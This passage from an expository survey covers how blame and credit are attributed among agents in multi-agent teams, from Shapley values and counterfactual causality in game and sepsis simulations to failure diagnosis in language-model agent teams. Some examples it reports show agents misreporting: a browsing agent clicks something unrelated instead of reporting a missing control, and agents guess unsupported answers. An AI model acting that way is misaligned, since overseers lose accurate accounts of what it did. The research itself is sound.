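Average participation never assigns too much blame, but it leaves 93% of the shortfall unassigned when all four agents have to change. Comparing blame across teams would therefore make the worst-coordinated team look the least responsible.

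### When the policies are only estimates

An investigator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from recorded behaviour. Suppose courier A is always ready to deliver and C opens the door in half of all runs, so C's true blame is 5. If the estimate from the recordings is 40%, using it directly gives C a blame of 6.

Triantafyllou and colleagues want to rule this out. They require Blackstone consistency, which means that uncertainty must never increase an agent's blame. The name comes from the English jurist who preferred ten guilty people to go free over one innocent person suffering. They calculate each agent's blame as the lowest that any plausible set of policies would give. If C's plausible range is 20% to 60%, its blame is 4.

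In both environments, plugging in the estimated policies typically over-blamed agents, and more so as the estimates got worse. The cautious method never over-blamed an agent, but it assigned less total blame as the estimates got worse. A compromise, which uses the plausible joint policy with the highest return, keeps the total within the true shortfall but can still over-blame an individual. The cautious method also took more computation. In the graph environment, cautious Shapley scores took about 92 seconds and ordinary ones about two.

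Average participation's scores stayed closest to those it would have given with known policies. The researchers measured this distance in absolute terms, which favours a rule with small scores over the Shapley value. A rule that never blamed anybody would be perfectly robust, as they point out, but it would give agents no reason to improve.

### Causes of a single outcome

After an accident, people want an explanation of that one run rather than an average over many. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) look for the actions that caused a particular outcome in teams whose members may see only part of the state.

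The basic question is whether the outcome would still have occurred if an action had been different. Running the simulator again can't answer it, because the new run would have different luck. The paper therefore uses a structural causal model, which treats every chance event as a fixed function of what came before and a hidden noise variable U:

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1},A_{t-1},U_t)$$

One infers the noise from the recorded run, changes the action and replays the run with the same noise.

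Data alone don't determine f. Suppose treatment X saves 50% of patients, treatment Y saves 80%, and a patient dies after X. If X saves the most resilient 50% of patients and Y the most resilient 80%, there is a 60% chance that Y would have saved this patient. If instead Y saves everyone X fails to save, and 60% of the patients X does save, the chance is 100%. Both models predict the same survival rates, so no trial that gives each patient one treatment could distinguish between them. The 2022 paper uses a class of models that excludes some implausible answers, and warns that this choice can significantly affect claims about causes.

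Even when f is known, the definition of a cause is disputed. In one of the paper's examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and poisons it at the first, but would have used the second if the water had still been clean. Changing the first action alone wouldn't have saved the victim, so under the simple test, the cause is the combination of poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second.

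An influential definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl allows other actions to be held fixed as they actually happened when testing whether an action was a cause. This correctly singles out the first poisoning, but it gives the wrong answer in another example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the assassin's action is held fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

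The paper's own definition starts from a smallest set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome. Each action replaced by a change is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the altered run. Otherwise, the change is only a contingency, a condition under which the cause counts. This definition gives the intuitive answer in both examples.

An earlier rule by Hana Chockler and Halpern turns causes into degrees of responsibility. For each cause, it divides the number of the agent's actions in that cause by the combined size of the cause and its contingency, and the agent's degree is the highest such fraction. The assassin, who would have tried again, gets ½, while one who would have given up after one attempt gets 1, so the rule makes the more determined killer less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving an agent's own contingencies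 out of the count. They also average over all causes, with adjustable weights.

These weights can change which agent gets more of the blame. The paper's test is a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. For one five-round game that ended 0–0, it lists 19 minimal sets of changes that would have won the game for the agents. By Chockler and Halpern's rule, agent 0 has a responsibility of 1 and agent 1 has 0.5, because agent 0 could have won the game by playing one different card. If all 19 sets count equally, agent 0 scores about 0.3 and agent 1 about 0.6, because agent 1 had more ways to change the result.

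Across 250 games, the older definitions often disagreed with the new one. In half of the six-round games, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two of the team's 12 actions. The largest combined change in the agents' responsibilities from correcting such errors ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the rule. The choice of definition therefore matters, but these results don't show that the new one is right, because errors were defined as violations of the paper's own conditions. The experiment also assumed that the policies and noise were known, and found causes by exhaustive search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces that search with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only promising changes.

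### An AI, a clinician and a patient with sepsis

An action can also affect the outcome through other agents' reactions. Suppose an AI recommends a treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the patient dies. A different recommendation would have saved the patient, but perhaps only because the clinician would have overridden it, not because the recommended treatment was any better.

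Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these cases by using three versions of the run. The first is the recorded run. In the second, the AI gives the alternative recommendation and everyone reacts naturally. In the third, the AI's recommendation and later actions stay as recorded, but the clinician acts as in the second. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the first.

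The calculation assumes noise monotonicity, which means that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order and more noise never moves the variable down that order. The resilience model of the two treatments is an example. Any observed behaviour is compatible with some model of this kind, so the assumption is convenient, but observations can't refute it. In a test with six agents and a known causal model, errors of up to 5 percentage points in the estimated policies did little harm. Assuming a wrong order could distort the effects considerably.

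In their sepsis simulator, the AI recommends one of eight treatments each round, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. A trust parameter, which is the same in every state, sets how readily the clinician accepts recommendations. The researchers took 100 failed treatments at each level of trust and tried every alternative action. They kept the 9,197 alternatives that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8.

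Much of this effect passed through the clinician. Even at a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Anyone looking only at the total effect would have blamed the AI's recommendation for outcomes that depended on the clinician's response.

### Splitting one effect among agents and states

The effects through the AI and through the clinician don't add up to the effect through both. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, therefore divide the total in two stages. Write Y(x, z) for the expected outcome if action x is taken but all later actions are those that would have followed action z. Then

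$$Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = \big[Y(\text{old},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})\big] + \big[Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{new})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect through the agents' later decisions, and the second is the effect through the environment. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 by ventilating the patient, and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice and giving vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, would have led to success with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came from the agents' later decisions and 0.446 from the patient's condition. Changing the patient's condition before the decisions would also give parts that add up to 0.82, but the split could differ, and the paper doesn't explain its choice of order.

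The Shapley value then divides the agents' part. The AI's later responses account for about 26% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%. The method divides the environment's part among individual states, according to how much knowing each state's chance events would reduce uncertainty about that part. Almost all of it goes to the patient's state at step 13. This shows where the outcome became predictable, not necessarily where a different decision would have helped. The method couldn't divide the environment's part if nothing were random.

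In a larger test with 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always summed to the joint effect, as they must by definition. The clinician's share fell as trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted all the AI's actions. That zero is a useful but easy check, since a clinician who never intervenes can't transmit an effect.

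In a test with two robots and a language model that plans for them, the researchers forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. The measure still gave the planner a score of zero and attributed the whole effect through agents to the robot, because the planner only gives instructions. If its instructions change but the robot's movements stay as recorded, the outcome doesn't change, and if the robot's movements change, the effect counts as the robot's. The measure therefore never assigns responsibility to a manager who acts only through others.

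### Hindsight, knowledge and duty

A counterfactual effect also uses information that the agent didn't have. Suppose courier A takes a corridor that is clear on 90% of nights instead of one that is clear on 50%, but tonight the first is blocked and the second is clear. The second corridor would have earned the team 10, so A's choice has the largest possible counterfactual effect, although it was the right choice given what A knew. The 2021 blame rules use each policy's average return, so they avoid this mistake but can't explain tonight's failure.

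Triantafyllou, Sukovic and their co-authors suggest using their decomposition to account for what an agent could have foreseen when assigning blame. In the vasopressor case, the clinician might be expected to predict the effect on the patient but not the responses of an unfamiliar AI. Leaving out the AI's share reduces the clinician's blame to 73.5%. That figure depends on a separate judgement about what the clinician could have foreseen. A clinician who had worked with the same AI for years might deserve 100% of the blame, and one who had no way of knowing that vasopressors would help might deserve none.

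Intentions also need separate treatment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method for comparing an agent's policy with the best and worst possible policies for bringing about a particular event. An agent that does nearly everything possible to cause a collision looks more suspicious than one that fails to prevent it, even if both runs end in the same crash.

Duties can conflict with causal scores. The appendix to the 2021 paper describes two drivers who collide at a junction. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident by acting differently, while the other obeyed every rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A score based only on outcomes puts more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this objection and present their rules as a complement to blame based on duties. For a team of robots, somebody would have to write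 down the duties, such as which robot must keep the doorway clear, before anyone could check whether a robot had broken them.

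## Attribution in teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can act, for example by searching the web or running code. In a team, the developer gives each agent a role, instructions and a set of tools, so its duties are usually written down. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to organise such a team. In AG2 the agents hold a conversation, in CrewAI they follow a fixed sequence or hierarchy of tasks, and in Magentic-One an orchestrator makes a plan, delegates parts of it to specialists and replans when necessary.

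The predators and apple harvesters learned by playing together, but most teams of language models are not trained together. Developers connect existing models with prompts. Exceptions include the system in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), where each worker learns from how much worse the team does without it.

The agents also exchange messages in ordinary language, so every run leaves a log that people and other models can read. Some researchers score agents over many tasks, as Heuillet and colleagues did for predators. Others search the log of a single failed run for the agent and step that went wrong.

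### Three choices behind a score

Lu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Agents that Matter* that no agent has a fixed importance. Its score depends on what someone does to the agent, on which other agents get the same treatment, and on how success is measured. Let u(S) be the team's average result when the experimenter has changed every agent in group S and left the others alone. Agent i's score is then

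$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w(S)\,\big(u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

The weights w(S) determine how much each group S counts. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the empty group, so it compares the original team with a team in which only agent i has changed. The Shapley value uses every group, with the usual Shapley weights.

S now contains the agents that have been changed, whereas in v(S) it contained those present. The score is the change the intervention causes, so a positive score means the team does better afterwards. If the intervention is removal, agents the team needs have negative scores. Removing robot C lowers the courier team's result by 10, so C's leave-one-out score is −10. Its Shapley value is −6.67.

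Lu and colleagues compare four interventions:

- Removal: the team runs without the agent.
- Judged removal: a language model reads the log of the whole team's run and decides whether the team would have succeeded without the agent.
- Replacement: a different model takes over the agent's role, prompt and tools.
- Prompt optimisation: the agent keeps its model but gets a new prompt, which an automatic optimiser developed on 100 practice tasks.

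The tests used four benchmarks. PlanCraft consists of crafting tasks in a text version of Minecraft, WorkBench of office tasks, BrowseComp-Plus of research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems. Each team has four or five specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4. There are four communication patterns: the agents work independently, share their findings with all their peers, report to an additional orchestrator, or have both an orchestrator and contact with their peers.

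Teams of this size are small enough that every coalition can be tested. The researchers calculated the scores from 100 tasks per benchmark and used another 200 to see what happens when a developer acts on the scores.

### An agent can be essential and hard to improve

The LiveCodeBench team consists of a Planner, a Coder, a Tester and a Reviewer. Only the Coder can write to the solution, so a team without one has nothing to submit. As expected, removing the Coder has a large effect in the two patterns without an orchestrator. Its Shapley value is −0.62 or −0.64, which means that the Coder accounts for more than 60 percentage points of the success rate. But giving the same Coder a better prompt adds only 2 to 3 points.

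Removing an orchestrator has a Shapley value of −0.16 to −0.34, while replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, changes success by between −0.04 and +0.03. The team needs an orchestrator, but which of these two models fills the role makes little difference.

Removal had a negative Shapley value in 91% of the 80 combinations of agent, benchmark and communication pattern. Replacement had much smaller effects, with a median size of 1.2 percentage points, and 46% of them were positive. This mixture of small gains and losses suggests that many replacements made no real difference.

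Replacement scores also depend on which model is substituted, much as scores in games depend on the stand-in. In another test on PlanCraft, one small model produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it had a similar effect to removing the agent.

A developer should therefore choose the intervention that matches the planned change. An earlier method, CG-OPO, uses removal scores to decide which agents should get better prompts. When Lu and colleagues improved one agent's prompt per team, the average success rate was 44.2%. It was 48.0% when they chose the agent by its leave-one-out score for prompt optimisation, and 49.1% when they used Shapley values.

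A practical drawback of these scores is that they can't be calculated until the optimiser has written new prompts for all the agents, so the ranking only determines which of those prompts to use. Using only some of them can still be worthwhile. On PlanCraft, teams with three new prompts succeeded in 44.2% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for teams in which every agent had a new prompt, and they used 25% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for).

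Lu and colleagues also use the removal scores to shrink a team. They rank agents from the highest score to the lowest, with the agent the team can most easily do without at the top. On WorkBench, removing that agent raised success by 3.5 percentage points and reduced token use by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, performance fell as soon as they removed any agent.

### Asking a judge instead of removing the agent

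Running every coalition is expensive, so an alternative is to have a language model judge estimate what would have happened. The table shows the cost of scoring all four communication patterns once, and the range of rank correlations between estimated and real results across four judge models and the four patterns. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge ordered the coalitions correctly, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one.

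| Benchmark | Leave-one-out by removal | Shapley values by removal | Shapley values by judge | Judges' rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | $213 | $705 | $27 | −0.08 to 0.80 |
| WorkBench | $44 | $145 | $15 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | $1,857 | $4,165 | $22 | −0.77 to 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | $625 | $1,354 | $23 | 0.54 to 0.87 |

The judges take little compute but are unreliable. On PlanCraft, their verdicts differed from the results of actually removing agents in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed. In the two patterns with an orchestrator, assigning every coalition the same average success rate would have been more accurate than any judge's estimates. GPT-5.4 was no better as a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism and majority voting did not consistently help.

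Part of the disagreement is noise. Repeating the real removals on PlanCraft gave results that had rank correlations of only 0.76 to 0.86 with the first set. A judge with a correlation of 0.80 therefore orders the coalitions about as well as a second experiment does, even if the judge's estimates are far too high.

The judges are probably optimistic because they read logs from runs in which the agent was present. The teammates' later messages build on that agent's work, so the judges may overestimate what information the teammates would have had without it. The LiveCodeBench results fit this explanation. The judges correctly gave teams without a Coder almost no chance when the agents worked independently, but predicted that such teams would succeed much more often when the agents communicated, even though none of these teams could write code.

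This can't be the only reason, because the judges also overestimated independent agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The full team succeeded in 4% of its tasks, yet the judges expected coalitions to succeed in 20% to 50%. They probably couldn't tell whether the answers in the log were right.

### When leave-one-out is enough

Leave-one-out and Shapley values ranked the agents similarly. The average rank correlation between them was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention, although an appendix to the paper gives 0.63 for replacement. For comparison, swapping two adjacent agents in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

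Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley values, with the largest reduction for replacement on WorkBench. For removal, the reduction was only 2.2- to 3.3-fold, because many of the extra coalitions that Shapley values require are small teams, which use fewer tokens.

The two methods agree partly because both easily identify an orchestrator or a Coder that the team can't work without. When Lu and colleagues kept such an agent in every coalition and compared only the other agents' scores, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average.

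Redundancy makes leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree more, as it did with the two couriers. The WorkBench team has two agents with the same role, handling email and customer records. For removal, their correlation was 0.50 when the agents worked independently and 0.10 when the agents shared their findings without an orchestrator.

Lu and colleagues also changed the agents one after another in the order that each method recommended. Averaged over all the steps, success was only 0.4 percentage points lower with leave-one-out than with Shapley values. This average slightly understates the difference between the methods, because it includes the original team and the team in which every agent has changed, which are the same for any ranking. Still, for a small team without duplicate roles, there is little reason to compute Shapley values.

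When agents contribute in several ways, Shapley values can capture contributions that a count of completed tasks would miss. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes propose strategies, vote on one another's proposals and compete to carry out the task. Without a shared memory of past tasks, the largest agent always had the highest Shapley value, even in settings where the team more often chose another agent to do the work. The paper's explanation is that the largest agent's votes helped the team choose well.

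### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

The third choice is the metric. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team in which one agent assigns a case to specialists, a lead physician summarises their discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and safety. The researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 in one agent at a time, then measured the team's accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and its performance on 200 medical ethics questions.

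The two rankings were nearly the reverse of each other. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain for any agent. The safety reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08.

An accuracy difference of 0.01 on 100 questions is one question. If the other accuracy differences are similarly small, their ranking could easily change in a repeat of the experiment, and the near-reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. The effects on ethics are larger. Replacing the models used for the specialist, the reasoning reviewer and the agent that assigns cases raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing three agents in the order of their ethics scores lowered ethics by 4.6 points, so the roles were useful even where the original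 model was not the best one to fill them.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to change these agents. They could also overlook an agent that adds a little accuracy but uses a large share of the tokens.

### Finding the mistake in a log

These scores are averages over many tasks, so they don't explain why a team failed on a particular task. To explain a single failure, researchers give a language model the log of the failed run and prompt it to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one where replacing the agent's wrong action with a correct one would have led to success.

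The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of logs from teams of agents. Several annotators read each log independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Some logs come from teams that an algorithm put together, which average 3.6 agents, and others from hand-crafted teams, which average 5.7.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given a whole log from a hand-crafted team, named the right agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%. An agent may act dozens of times in a run, so a model can name the right agent because of an action unrelated to the failure. A developer who knows only which agent was named might then rewrite the wrong part of its prompt.

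The layout of the log makes a surprisingly large difference to step accuracy. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) found that grouping consecutive steps by the same agent was enough to raise Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs from 20.63% to 48.41%. The stronger Opus 5 improved only from 46.40% to 48.80%, presumably because it could already work out the structure without the grouping.

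The full method uses one model to turn the log into a graph. Each node summarises what an agent received and produced, and an arrow shows that a later step reused something faulty from an earlier one. A second model starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm from the original log that the error came from there. The table shows the results with Opus 5.

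| Accuracy on Who&When | Algorithm-generated: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Hand-crafted: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 with the raw log | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Best earlier result | 51.6% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 72.4% |
| Influence graph | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The new method found the labelled step in about four more of the 125 algorithm-generated logs than the best earlier method. On the hand-crafted logs, it only tied with two older methods, at 17 of 58. However, 84% of its answers for the algorithm-generated logs were within three steps of the labelled one, which may be close enough for a developer who plans to read that part of the log anyway.

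Such percentages also need a baseline. If the labelled step is usually near the end, a program can score well by always guessing the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends testing three fixed guesses (the first, middle and last step), choosing the best on half of the runs and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Only the amount by which a method beats this guess is evidence that it uses the log's contents.

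### Uncertain labels and planted errors

Some of the low accuracy is due to uncertain labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 Who&When logs and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

Nine of the 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Correcting either agent might have saved the run, so naming one culprit is arbitrary, as it is for two redundant couriers who both stay in their corner. In seven cases, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step at all. (Some logs had more than one of these problems.)

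*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces a benchmark that accepts several plausible attributions for one failure. It argues that language models appear weak at this task largely because of how earlier benchmarks were designed.

Another solution is to create failures with a known cause. For *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed part of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, producing 12,326 failed runs in which the error responsible is known. *AgenTracer* used a similar process to train a small model, which beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points. Shefin and colleagues likewise planted faults in game-playing teams. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than one that a capable model makes by itself.

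Accuracy varies greatly between benchmarks. The method in *ReCast* (2026) ranked the correct step first in 84.05% of runs on the AFTraj-2K benchmark, but in only 27.04% of the Magentic-One runs in the TraceElephant benchmark. A single accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would diagnose a developer's own team of agents.

### Rerunning the task with a change

A diagnosis from a log is a hypothesis about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. DoVer, Ma and colleagues' system, tests such hypotheses. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, one for each new plan, and uses a language model to suggest a cause for each attempt's failure. The model then rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions. DoVer restores the saved state just before that point, makes the change and lets the team continue. It does this three times to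 reduce the influence of chance.

A hypothesis is validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, it is partly validated when the team follows the new instruction and makes clear progress, and refuted when the team follows the instruction but does not make clear progress. All other cases are inconclusive.

| Source of the tasks | Hypotheses | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
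|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

One refuted hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and instructing it to do so again changed nothing. Reading the log alone would not have revealed this mistake in the diagnosis. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents lacked the necessary tools. In one case, DoVer instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

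Across these tasks, 18% to 28% of the reruns succeeded, and on a set of maths problems 49% did. It is hard to tell how many of these successes were due to the changes. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer, neither of which repaired any of 26 failures. But those methods don't restart the team from an earlier point, so the comparison doesn't show how often a restart without any change would have worked. The doubt is greatest for the maths problems. The team had solved 91% of them at the first attempt, so some of the failures may have been slips that a second attempt would avoid.

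Luan and colleagues measured the role of luck directly. They collected 536 failed runs on difficult web tasks and restarted each task up to three times without any guidance, which repaired 6.90% of the failures. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

A rerun can succeed without correcting the original mistake. One team had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve but couldn't find the weather data. On a rerun it still couldn't find the data, so it guessed 30% from general knowledge and happened to be right.

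Luan and colleagues reduce the influence of chance by replaying the recorded outputs of all models and tools up to a chosen point, then letting the team act freely. In their most successful method, a judge watches the run for symptoms such as repeated actions or ignored errors. When it finds one, the program replays the run up to that point and gives the agent advice about that symptom. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for an intervention at a random point. But agents at the random points received no advice about a symptom, so the experiment doesn't show whether the timing or the advice mattered more.

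### Restoring the moment before the mistake

A rerun tests a cause only if everything except the intended change stays the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should measure whether they have restored the original state, and that none of the existing methods examined in the paper does this.

Their own test shows how restarting from a saved state can go wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, and checked that the saved copies were identical. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like one another, but in 9 of the 24 states they behaved differently from the original run. When tools failed more often, the number rose to 20. The saved state didn't include the position of the random number generator, so different tool calls failed after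 the restart. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all cases, so checking only for success or failure would have missed the differences.

Language models add randomness that is harder to control. In one case, Luan and colleagues reran their model three times with identical histories at its least random setting and got three different unsupported answers. An exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers. Researchers can instead run many continuations with and without the change and compare how often they succeed. This takes more computation than a single rerun but gives much better evidence of whether the suspected cause mattered.

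### What carries over from games

None of these papers applies the same attribution method to both a game-playing team and a language-model team, so we can only compare the results indirectly. Leave-one-out fails for duplicate office agents just as it does for couriers, because the effect of redundancy on the calculation doesn't depend on how the agents are built. The choice of intervention also matters in both settings, and it may matter more for language models because a developer can change an agent's model or prompt as easily as remove the agent.

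Removal is harder to define here because some language-model systems stop working when one agent is missing, whereas the game continues if a predator stands still. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that removal is meaningful only if the smaller system can still run. Some researchers give a team that can't run a score of zero. Even an orchestrator that gives poor instructions can then get all the credit, because the software can't run without one.

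StateMask and EMAI use random actions, but language models have no good equivalent. A random tool call could delete a file, and random words would confuse the other agents in a way that no realistic failure would. The closest substitute is to have the same model choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this at a selected step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Like *CARL*, it misses a mistake that an agent makes every time. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method has so far been validated only on two artificial models.

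Methods that need many episodes also become expensive. Based on the leave-one-out figures for BrowseComp-Plus, one attempt at one question costs roughly 80 cents, so the 10,000 episodes that Heuillet and colleagues ran for five agents would cost about $8,000. These teams have only four to six agents, so the number of coalitions is less of a problem than in a battle with 27 units.

The largest open question is how teammates respond to a missing agent. Predators that trained as a group of three may never have learned to hunt while one of them stands still, so part of the loss after a removal could come from the unfamiliar situation. A language model can be told that a teammate is absent and may take over its work if it has the right tools. Removal would then measure how replaceable the agent is more than how much it contributed. The existing experiments can't answer this question because their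 agents have different tools. In LiveCodeBench, for example, no teammate could take over from the Coder, however well it understood the problem. A fairer test would be to give every agent the same tools and tell only half of the teams about the missing member.
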